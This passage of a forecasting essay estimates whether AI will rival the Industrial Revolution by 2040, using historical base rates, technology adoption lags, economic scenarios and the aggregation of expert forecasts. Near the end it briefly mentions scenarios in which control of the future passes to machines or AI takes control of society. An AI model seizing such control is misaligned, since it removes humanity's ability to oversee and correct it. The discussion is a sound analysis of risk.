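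Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies them by about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI can provide evidence that strong. He guesses that people living at an ordinary time would have about a 1% chance of seeing equally striking signs, since the Reformation and the two world wars must also have seemed pivotal to those who lived through them. This gives a factor of 100 at most, which raises 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

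Toby Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the conclusion depended mostly on the starting probability, and that this probability was wrong. Some events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so they are more likely to come early than late. For these, Ord prefers a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next one at 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives about 1 in 2,000 for this century.

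Ord also thinks counting people makes more sense than counting years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the coming century as about a twentieth of human history. That raises the probability to about 5%, or 2.5% under his preferred variant of the rule. Either figure is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's, and fairly modest evidence could raise it above 10%.

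MacAskill replied that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever born should have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born. MacAskill also objected that the result depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Starting with the Industrial Revolution gives a far higher probability than starting with the first humans.

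MacAskill's later paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), calls Ord's proposal a red herring but acknowledges that today's unusually fast growth is a strong reason to think the present is important. Growth of even 2% a year can't continue for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to support an economy many trillions of times the size of today's. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), by a philosopher at the same institute, criticizes both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

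MacAskill's tiny probabilities don't apply to the LEAP question, because to reach Level 9 AI only has to match about ten past technologies, not outdo everything in the next million centuries. Ord's use of Laplace's rule doesn't fit well either, because one Level 9 doesn't prevent another, but his idea of counting people is useful. If the coming century amounts to a twentieth of human history when measured by people, and history has produced ten Level 9s, the coming century should produce about half of one. That gives a 7.5% chance over 15 years, the same as the estimate based on the last 600 years.

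MacAskill's warning about false alarms does apply here, but the factor of 100 implied by his own guess is surprisingly favorable to AI. It would raise the 1% for a Level 7 technology to 50%, which is more than the experts gave. That factor assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, which seems too low for technologies, since enthusiasts have made grand claims for so many of them. If 5% of the technologies that stopped at Level 7 or 8 once looked as promising as AI does now, the factor is at most 20, and the 1% rises to no more than 17%.

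### Comparing the starting points

Laplace's rule is more useful for the general-purpose technologies since 1850. If none of ten reached Level 9, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of reaching it. The table compares this with the other starting points, using the experts' Wave 1 answers.

| Starting point | Starting chance of Level 9 or above | Experts' figure | Factor needed |
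|---|---|---|---|
| One Level 9 every thousand years | 1.5% | 32% | 31 |
| One Level 9 every 200 years | 7.5% | 32% | 6 |
| Any technology that reaches Level 7 | 1% | 38% | 61 |
| Any technology that reaches Level 8 | 10% | 51% | 9 |
| All 24 general-purpose technologies | 20% | 38% | 2.5 |
| General-purpose technologies since 1850 | 8% | 38% | 7 |

The factor of 61 comes from the least informative starting point, which groups AI with credit cards. Three of the other starting points give 7.5% to 10% and require a factor of 6 to 9. They are still somewhat generous, because the two based on years cover any technology, not just AI, and the other four mostly ignore how long a technology took to reach its final rank.

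### What sets AI apart

The factor of 61 can be split into two steps. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology raises the probability from 1% to 8%, a factor of about 9. The remaining factor of about 7 has to come from showing that AI differs from electricity, computers and the other recent examples in a way that makes Level 9 more likely.

The first step is nearly complete. People use AI in many different kinds of work, it is improving quickly, and it has begun to produce discoveries. But it doesn't yet fully meet one of Bekar and colleagues' criteria for a general-purpose technology, that it has no close substitutes. A modern city would stop working without electricity, whereas most programmers and office workers could still do their jobs without AI, although more slowly, by going back to the methods they used in 2022. The computer went through a similar stage. Bekar and colleagues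 judge that it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990.

None of these features is strong evidence for the second step, because other technologies had them and never came near Level 9. Lasers are used in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but they fitted easily into the existing economy and caused little disruption. Airplanes improved enormously in the fifty years before the Moon landing and the Boeing 747, and much less in the fifty years after. Hydrogen fuel cells seemed to have many features of a general-purpose technology, but engineers couldn't make them efficient enough for wide use. Excitement and investment around AI are even weaker evidence, since breeder reactors attracted plenty of both.

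The best candidate for the second step is AI's ability to come up with new ideas, which no other technology on the list has. Past claims about AI's abilities have been badly wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But AI has now solved some problems that mathematicians had not. No technology that went on to disappoint had a comparable achievement at this stage, so these results are much better evidence than the promises of the 1960s.

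Whether they are worth a factor of 7 is debatable. That is more than twice what MacAskill allows for a decent medical trial, and so far AI has shown this ability mainly in mathematics, where it doesn't have to wait for experiments. A factor of 3 seems easy to defend, and would raise the 8% to about 21%. Justifying the experts' 38% would probably require evidence that AI can also speed up research in fields such as medicine and energy.

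## How long major technologies take to change society, and whether 2040 is too soon

A technology can end up among the most important in history and still have changed very little after twenty years. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to have their largest effect on productivity. The LEAP question is about AI's impact by the end of 2040, so even an expert who is sure that AI will one day reach Level 9 must still judge whether it will do so by then.

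### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker over more than a century afterward. It counts both the increase in steam power per worker and the fall in the cost of that power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With about 9.7 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8% of national income. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05% a year.

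The table sets his results for steam beside the estimates he cites for computers in American business.

| Technology | Period | Years since the starting date | Added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain (Watt's patent, 1769) | 1760–1800 | Up to 31 | 0.01% |
| | 1800–1830 | 31–61 | 0.02% |
| | 1830–1850 | 61–81 | 0.20% |
| | 1850–1870 | 81–101 | 0.38% |
| | 1870–1910 | 101–141 | 0.21% |
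| Computers in the US (microprocessor, about 1970) | 1974–1990 | 4–20 | 0.68% |
| | 1991–1995 | 21–25 | 0.87% |
| | 1996–2001 | 26–31 | 1.79% |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity during the classic years of the Industrial Revolution. In 1830 it supplied only as much power as waterwheels did. It added most to productivity between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years in one paper, while *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures roughly match the start and end of that period.

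Much of the delay was due to engineering. Watt's engine burned about two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, but textile mills couldn't run high-pressure engines economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Railways brought benefits sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, investors put large sums into the network, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Railways account for most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870, so heavy investment can shorten the delay.

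Even at its peak, steam added less than 0.4% a year to output per worker. The figures in the table add up to a gain of a little over 20% over the whole 150 years. By the same calculation, computers raised output per worker in American business by more than that in under thirty years, although the two totals would be close after Crafts's correction for the generous way American statisticians measure falling computer prices. Yet most people would say that the Industrial Revolution mattered far more than the computer has so far. Crafts's estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the growth of factory towns, and steam was only one part of the Industrial Revolution.

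### Electricity

Power stations opened in New York and London around 1881. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) takes these figures from a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, who used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

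In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been. Others used a motor for each group of machines. They kept the shafts and the building, and the savings were small.

The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and shut down one department without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and the old ones still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one industry at a time.

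David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show that the productivity gains from electricity came suddenly. American manufacturers' output, relative to the labor and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Devine (1983) gives almost the same share for 1929, and notes that this was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

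Electricity was only part of the cause. Power became much cheaper once large regional utilities replaced small local plants. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. That gave manufacturers a strong reason to save labor. Part of the forty-year delay was therefore a wait for the right economic conditions, which a better motor wouldn't have shortened.

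### Computers, and why the statistics lag

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the joke was unfair. Computers added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. He suggests the real puzzle is why people expected so much. Still, the largest gains came after 1995, about 25 years after the first microprocessors.

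Some of the delay in the statistics arises because they don't count reorganization as output. Suppose a company has 100 employees, each producing one unit of output. It assigns five of them to sort out its records and redesign jobs around AI, so output falls to 95. Two years later the five return to their old jobs, everybody works 10% faster, and output is 110. The statistics show productivity falling by 5% and then rising by 16%, although the real improvement was 10%. Economists call this pattern the J-curve.

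Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, thinks companies are now near the bottom of such a curve. He told an audience at Harvard in September 2026 that AI needs information about a company as well as ability, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026). Large companies keep their data in separate systems behind security barriers, and a model that can't access the data may not help much.

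Some benefits may never show up in economic statistics. If AI helps someone understand a diagnosis or settle a dispute with a landlord, gross domestic product (GDP) hardly changes.

### Where 2040 falls on the old timelines

AI's effect on society could be measured from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew researchers to the methods behind today's AI, or from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The end of 2040 is 28 years after the first date and 18 years after the second.

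| Technology | Same point if AI's clock starts in 2022 | Same point if AI's clock starts in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, from 1769 | 1787: almost no effect on productivity | 1797: almost no effect on productivity |
| Electricity, from 1881 | 1899: under 5% of factory power | 1909: still short of half of factory power |
| Computers, from about 1970 | 1988: adding about 0.7% a year | 1998: adding about 1.8% a year |

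In five of the six cases, the largest gains were still to come. Only the computer's timeline with the earlier start puts 2040 in the middle of a boom.

The delays have been getting shorter, from about 80 years to 40 to 25. If they kept shrinking at that rate, AI's delay would be about 14 years, and its boom would arrive around 2026 counting from the earlier starting date or 2036 from the later one. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the starting dates are debatable. Crude steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than fifty years before Watt's patent, and counting from then would make steam's delay well over a century.

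Society can also change before productivity does. A British observer in 1850 could see that railways were transforming travel, although steam's largest productivity gains were only beginning. Nuclear weapons, which Silver puts at Level 9, were used on Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, because a few governments could use them without millions of people changing how they worked. An AI catastrophe could happen as quickly. The historical delays are therefore a strong argument against a fast economic transformation, but a weaker one against AI reaching Level 9 by 2040.

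### How far AI has spread

By late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, 18% of American firms were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. The share was higher when weighted by employment, at 32%, because large firms adopt sooner. Workers used generative AI for some of their own tasks in 23% of firms.

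A firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for very little. To allow for this, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and assume that people used it about one time in ten when they did those tasks. Together, these figures imply that people used AI for 1.4% of all the work in the economy. The earlier range of 1.6% to 6.6% of work hours is somewhat higher, but it includes hours in which AI helped only a little.

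AI is spreading far faster than electricity did if we count the firms using it, but its lead is smaller if we count the work it does. AI's share of work rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, while electric motors' share of factory power rose by at most about 0.25 points a year up to 1900. The comparison is rough because the AI figure covers the whole economy and the electricity figure covers only factories.

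AI's effect on American productivity is still too small to see clearly in national statistics. Korinek and colleagues' method implies that AI had raised productivity by a total of 0.25% to 0.4% by mid-2026, based on their lowest and highest estimates of how much AI speeds up a task. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary year's growth.

Estimates of what today's AI could do are larger. Based on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, McCrory calculates that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth as their use spreads over the next decade. That would match the most that computers ever added. But The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved an earlier estimate after accounting for tasks at which Claude failed. The same correction would cut 1.8 points to about 0.9.

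### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built their model to show how different assumptions about AI lead to different economies. They assign no probabilities to its three scenarios, which all start from the same mid-2026 figures.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
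| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a worker's | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first three assumptions largely determine how much AI raises output, and the model multiplies them together. It measures the productivity gain in logarithms, which makes it 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme one:

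modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012

extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

The extreme result is 20 times the modest one, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of three. Someone who expects AI to be slightly more capable, widely adopted and useful than another person does can therefore reach a very different forecast. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people adopted it as slowly as in the modest one, the product would be 0.08, a third of the extreme gain. The last two assumptions mainly affect wages and unemployment.

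Korinek and colleagues project only to 2030, largely because they leave out robots, which could matter a lot after that. As a rough guide to 2040, suppose growth in each scenario continued at its 2030 rate for ten more years. The American economy would then be about 6% larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 50% larger in the substantial one, and five times as large in the extreme one. Judged by output alone, only the extreme scenario looks like a second Industrial Revolution by 2040. The substantial one, which Korinek and colleagues describe as more significant than the internet, looks more like Level 8.

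Hardly any of the growth comes from new inventions. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because researchers must still wait for physical work such as experiments, and discoveries take years to accumulate. The model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so Korinek and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. This limits what we can learn from the model about Level 9, since the best argument for that level is that AI will make discoveries of its own.

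The three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so today's weak productivity figures fit all three. Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

### The public, AI company staff and economists

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI, and ran the answers through the model. The median result for 2030 was close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of people held views in line with the extreme one, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

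*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees think AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, in the model the median employee's answers imply growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public. The largest source of the gap is how much time each group thinks AI saves.

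The employees may have a better view of what is coming, or they may be generalizing from an unusual workplace. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suspect that many AI insiders are doing the latter. They accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country.

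Other economists expect less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in spring 2026, found that the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet their median forecast for economic growth through 2030 was 2.5% a year, barely above recent rates, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The reasons they gave in the study included the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robotic factories.

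The Institute also asked economists what would happen if AI progress were extremely rapid. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their forecast of 3.5% annual growth by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The increase of about one percentage point is similar to the rise in computers' contribution to growth in the late 1990s. The forecast seems too low for AI that can outdo the best human scientists and has had twenty years to spread. The economists may be relying too heavily on past technologies, none of which could do research.

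Disagreement about AI's abilities explained only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. The forecasters differed far more over what a given level of ability would do to the economy. More impressive test results or famous proofs might therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer together.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Past delays may be a poor guide to AI if it can do much of the reorganizing needed to put it to use. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, sort the company's records and teach its employees, whereas electric motors could not design the factories that made the best use of them. AI also runs on phones and computers that people already own.

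Anthropic offers some evidence for this, because its employees have unusual access to AI and good reason to rebuild their work around it. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Other companies might catch up as they reorganize, but Anthropic's employees also do a lot of programming, which suits AI better than most work does.

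Investment is also growing quickly. The five largest cloud computing companies spent about $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and a paper described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* estimates that they will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The railways are an encouraging precedent, but data centers are more like power stations than redesigned factories. They make AI plentiful and cheap, but every hospital, bank and government office still has to change how it works.

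AI's reliability limits how much of that change it can manage alone. In the analysis reported by The Decoder, Claude succeeded at about half of tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours when companies ran it through their own software. When people used it in conversation and could correct it along the way, it succeeded as often on tasks of about 19 hours. Newer models do better, so this obstacle should shrink, but others are less technical. An AI agent could reorganize a hospital's records in a weekend once somebody gave it access and accepted responsibility for its mistakes.

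Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require several unlikely things at once, including automation across the whole economy, customers able to buy the extra output, and no hugely destructive cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concludes instead that explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios than its researchers had thought. It also warns that economists who keep adding bottlenecks to a model may just be building in the answer they want. That is a fair criticism of models, but real bottlenecks did hold back electricity.

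A panelist who expects Level 9 by 2040 through economic change is in effect assuming that AI will spread roughly twice as fast as electric motors did, which is less extreme than it may seem. Electric motors went from under 5% of factory power in 1900 to just over 50% in 1919. If AI follows a similar S-shaped curve from the 10% that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, people will be using it for about half of the work it suits around 2040. That is roughly where American factories stood in 1919, just before their productivity surged. At twice the speed, AI would reach the halfway point around 2033, leaving about seven years for productivity to rise. AI probably will spread faster than electric motors did, since companies don't have to put up new buildings to use it, but as of late 2026 the adoption figures were too new to show whether it was spreading twice as fast.

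## What the spread of probability across the levels implies

In spring 2026 the experts put 35% on Level 8, 24% on Level 9, 11% on Level 10 and 30% on lower levels. If this spread is reduced to a single answer, the most likely level and the mean level both put AI at about the rank of electricity, while the expected size of its impact puts it slightly above agriculture.

### Most likely level, mean level and expected impact

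Count the effect of a Level 8 technology as one unit. If each step on Silver's scale multiplies the effect by ten, Level 9 is worth 10 units and Level 10 is worth 100. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives

expected impact = 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 0.35 + 2.4 + 11 ≈ 13.8 units

The lower levels add at most 0.03 units. Level 10 has only 11% of the probability but accounts for about 80% of the total. Level 8, the most likely level, accounts for less than 3%.

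The mean level among experts who answered both waves was 8.06, which corresponds to 10^0.06, or about 1.15 units. This is so much lower because averaging the levels treats every step as equal, although going from Level 8 to Level 9 adds 9 units and going from Level 9 to Level 10 adds 90.

The summaries are useful for different questions. Level 8 is the best single guess at AI's rank, but it doesn't measure how much is at stake. Similarly, a homeowner's most likely loss from fire this year is zero, but an insurer has to charge for the expected loss.

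The superforecasters gave nearly the same probabilities as the experts, but their forecasts imply an expected impact of about 11.2 units, roughly a fifth lower than the experts'. Almost all of the difference comes from the 2.5 extra percentage points that the experts gave to Level 10.

### How fragile the total is

Moving half of Level 10's probability to Level 8 would lower the total from 13.8 to about 8.3 units, while moving half of Level 8's probability to Level 7 would lower it by less than 0.2. The total therefore depends mostly on the 11% given to Level 10, which is also the probability supported by the least evidence. The panel's only example of a Level 10 is the rise of humans, which gives forecasters almost nothing to learn from.

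Averages also tend to exaggerate small probabilities. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors push an average towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below zero or above 100%. Suppose ten experts all believe Level 10 has a 2% chance. Nine write 2%, but one misreads the scale and writes 50%. The average is then 6.8%, while the median is still 2%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* also notes that combined forecasts tend to overestimate the chances of unlikely events.

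Another objection is that the steps are only roughly tenfold. Nobody has measured whether agriculture mattered three, ten or fifty times as much as electricity. The table repeats the calculation with other step sizes, counting everything below Level 8 as Level 7. The last row uses the ratio of energy between successive earthquake magnitudes.

| Effect of going up one level | Expected impact, in Level 8 units | Share from Level 10 |
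|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 31% |
| 3 times | 2.2 | 46% |
| 5 times | 4.4 | 63% |
| 10 times | 13.8 | 80% |
| 32 times | 121 | 93% |

Level 10 also has no upper limit. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that AI smarter than humans might belong at Level 11, because it would change the destiny of the universe and not just of Earth. If a tenth of the experts' Level 10 probability belonged there, that 1.1% would add another 11 units, raising the total to almost 24.

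Quoting 13.8 as an estimate of anything would therefore be a mistake. A weaker conclusion is much better supported. Even if each level has only twice the effect of the one below it, the experts' probabilities put about two-thirds of the expected impact in Levels 9 and 10, so looking only at the most likely level leaves out most of it.

### What an average hides

If 100 experts give Level 9 or above an average probability of 35%, they might all have put it at 35%, or 35 might be certain that AI will get there while 65 are certain that it won't. In the first case, the experts agree that the question is open. In the second, they all claim to know the answer, and at least 35 of them are wrong. A government advised by the divided panel should find out why its members disagree, because one side may have noticed something that the other has missed.

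Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. On questions with numerical answers, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range. The Institute fits a curve to each expert's answers and mixes the curves. The total variation in the mixture is the average variation within the experts' curves plus the variation between their central estimates. Across these questions, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63%.

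The calculation probably leaves out the question on Silver's scale, because that question asks for probabilities instead of ranges. If the same split applied to it, though, the experts' individual probabilities for Level 9 or above would have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. For example, half the panel could say 1% and the other half 69%, which looks more like two groups with very different views than a shared belief in 35%.

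The experts' individual forecasts provide some direct evidence of disagreement. Level 8 was the most likely outcome in the panel's average distribution, but only about half of the experts had it as their own most likely outcome. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 80% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less.

### Why averaging can make good forecasts too cautious

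Even an average of perfectly calibrated forecasts can be badly calibrated. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and two forecasters have independent clues that are each right 80% of the time. Each forecaster says 80% when their clue points towards the event and 20% when it points away. When both say 80%, so does their average. But two independent clues now point the same way, and the actual chance is

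0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

The average is too low because it ignores the fact that the second clue adds information to the first.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves a general version of this for a large family of scoring rules. If forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly on average, the average of their forecasts is underconfident, and the more they disagree, the more underconfident it is. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their mixed curves have this problem.

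Krüger also proves that the average forecast scores better than the individual forecasts typically do. Suppose half the panel gives Level 9 or above a 60% chance and the other half gives it 10%. The scores in the table are squared errors, so lower is better.

| Outcome | Score for 60% | Score for 10% | Average of those scores | Score for the panel's 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches Level 9 or above | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.485 | 0.4225 |
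| AI doesn't | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.1225 |

The panel's average scores better by 0.0625 whatever happens. It scores worse than the half that turns out to be closer, but nobody knows yet which half that is.

Researchers sometimes correct an underconfident average by moving it away from a starting value. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022) write the correction as

corrected forecast = starting value + α × (average − starting value)

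where α is above 1 if the average is too cautious. With α at 1.5 and a starting value of 10%, roughly what the rarity of such technologies suggests, the experts' 35% becomes 47.5%. With a starting value of 50%, it becomes 27.5%. The low starting value makes more sense here, since nobody would call it a coin flip whether a new technology will match agriculture. If the experts' average is underconfident, then, 35% is probably too low.

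But it may not be underconfident. Satopää (2014) shows that the right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both forecasters in the example had seen the same clue, 80% would have been the right answer. AI experts read many of the same papers and use the same models, and much of their disagreement seems to come from interpreting that evidence differently.

Individual experts may also be overconfident, as many past forecasters were. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a 2004 result showing that averaging can improve calibration in that case. Since these effects work in opposite directions and nobody has measured them for this question, statistical grounds alone give little reason to adjust the 35%.

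### How the choice of panelists matters

The result also depends on who takes part. The Institute's weighting can't correct an imbalance it didn't measure, and such an imbalance could matter a lot for Level 10. Suppose a tenth of the panel gives Level 10 a 60% chance and everybody else gives it 5.5%, for an average of 11%. If the first group made up only a twentieth of the wider field, the field's average would be about 8%. That difference could leave the most likely level unchanged, but it would lower the expected impact by more than 2.5 units.

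The experts who declined to take part are a bigger unknown, because they outnumber the participants by more than nine to one. If they would have assigned an average probability of 25% to Level 9 or above, the figure for everyone on the recruitment lists would be about 26%. They might equally have assigned a higher probability than the panel did, since staff at the leading AI companies were among those least likely to join.

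When the Institute let invited experts suggest others, it asked each to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This was a sensible precaution against recruiting only like-minded people. The suggestions led to 172 more invitations.

The number of experts completing the survey also fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% before the third. If people who expect little from AI drop out first, the panel's average will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing the same people's answers in Waves 1 and 8 avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the people who stayed were typical to begin with.

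### Whether the forecasts fit together

The experts' AGI forecast is a check on their 35%. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25% chance that it comes in 2039 or earlier. Together, these answers imply about a 20% chance that most panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

Let a be the chance that AI reaches Level 9 or above if the panel agrees on AGI by 2039, and b the chance if it doesn't. Then

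0.35 = 0.20 × a + 0.80 × b

Even if AGI made Level 9 certain, the chance of reaching Level 9 without AGI would have to be 19%. If the chance with AGI is only 60%, because AGI that arrives in 2038 would have little time to change society, the chance without it has to be 29%. On this reading, the experts see a substantial chance of a second Industrial Revolution without AGI.

That isn't absurd, because the Institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A system that transformed medicine and energy but couldn't match the best trial lawyers wouldn't count as AGI, though it might well deserve a 9. The question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives.

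The gap could also be an artifact of comparing medians (the 80% and the 25%) with a mean (the 35%). The table shows three hypothetical experts whose medians match the published ones.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if it comes | AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 75% | 37% | 33% |

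The median chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%, but the mean is 33%, nearly as high as the experts' figure for Level 9 or above. A minority who strongly expect early AGI would be enough to close most of the gap. Multiplying medians doesn't reliably give the right median either. If the moderate had given 80% in the second column, the enthusiast 5% and the skeptic 25%, the median chance of AGI by 2039 would be 12.5%.

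Level 10 is harder to reconcile with the AGI forecasts. AI probably could not rival the rise of humans by 2040 without first meeting the AGI definition. If the chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%, an 11% chance of Level 10 implies that more than half of the futures with AGI by then reach Level 10 by the end of 2040, some of them within a year or two of AGI. If the chance of AGI is instead 33%, the mean in the table, a third of them do, which is still fast.

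The Institute could check this properly by comparing each expert's answers across questions. Someone who gives AGI by 2039 a 5% chance and Level 10 a 20% chance has probably misunderstood one of the questions. If many experts gave answers like that, that would be a good reason to trust the 11% less.

### Good and bad outcomes

Expected impact measures only the size of AI's effects, so it counts a catastrophe and a golden age equally. Silver's book includes a chart of how good or bad AI might be at each level, which, according to Mowshowitz, gives even odds that a Level 10 would be very good or very bad. Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse than that, because control of the future would quickly pass to machines smarter than people. He is far more optimistic about the lower levels, and would be at least 90% confident of a substantially good result if AI stopped at Level 7.

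If good effects count as positive and bad ones as negative, even odds of a good or bad outcome at Level 10 cancel its 11 units. That leaves at most 2.8 units, the total from the other levels if everything there goes well. Even then, the overall total becomes negative if the chance that a Level 10 turns out badly is above about 63%. A modest change of opinion about the least certain part of the forecast can therefore change whether AI looks good or bad on balance.

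In LEAP's Wave 9, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI-related catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Even in the rapid case, the chance by 2040 is presumably below 5%, so most of the 11% for Level 10 seems to represent outcomes other than mass death. These could still include outcomes that most people would hate, such as AI taking control without killing anyone.

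A Level 9 could also be good in some ways and terrible in others. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Panelists who expected more countries to become authoritarian argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. The same AI could also be curing diseases, and the panel's figure for Level 9 doesn't measure how experts would weigh such benefits against the harms.

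### Planning for a one-in-three chance

A government that plans only for the most likely outcome will prepare for AI to matter about as much as electricity did. That may be a costly mistake if preparing for something bigger is fairly cheap. Suppose the government could spend $10 billion on a benefits system able to handle sudden mass unemployment, and the system would save $100 billion if AI reached Level 9 or above and nothing otherwise. At the experts' probability of 35%, the expected saving is $35 billion. The spending is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so the government doesn't have to decide whether the experts' figure should be 20% or 45%.

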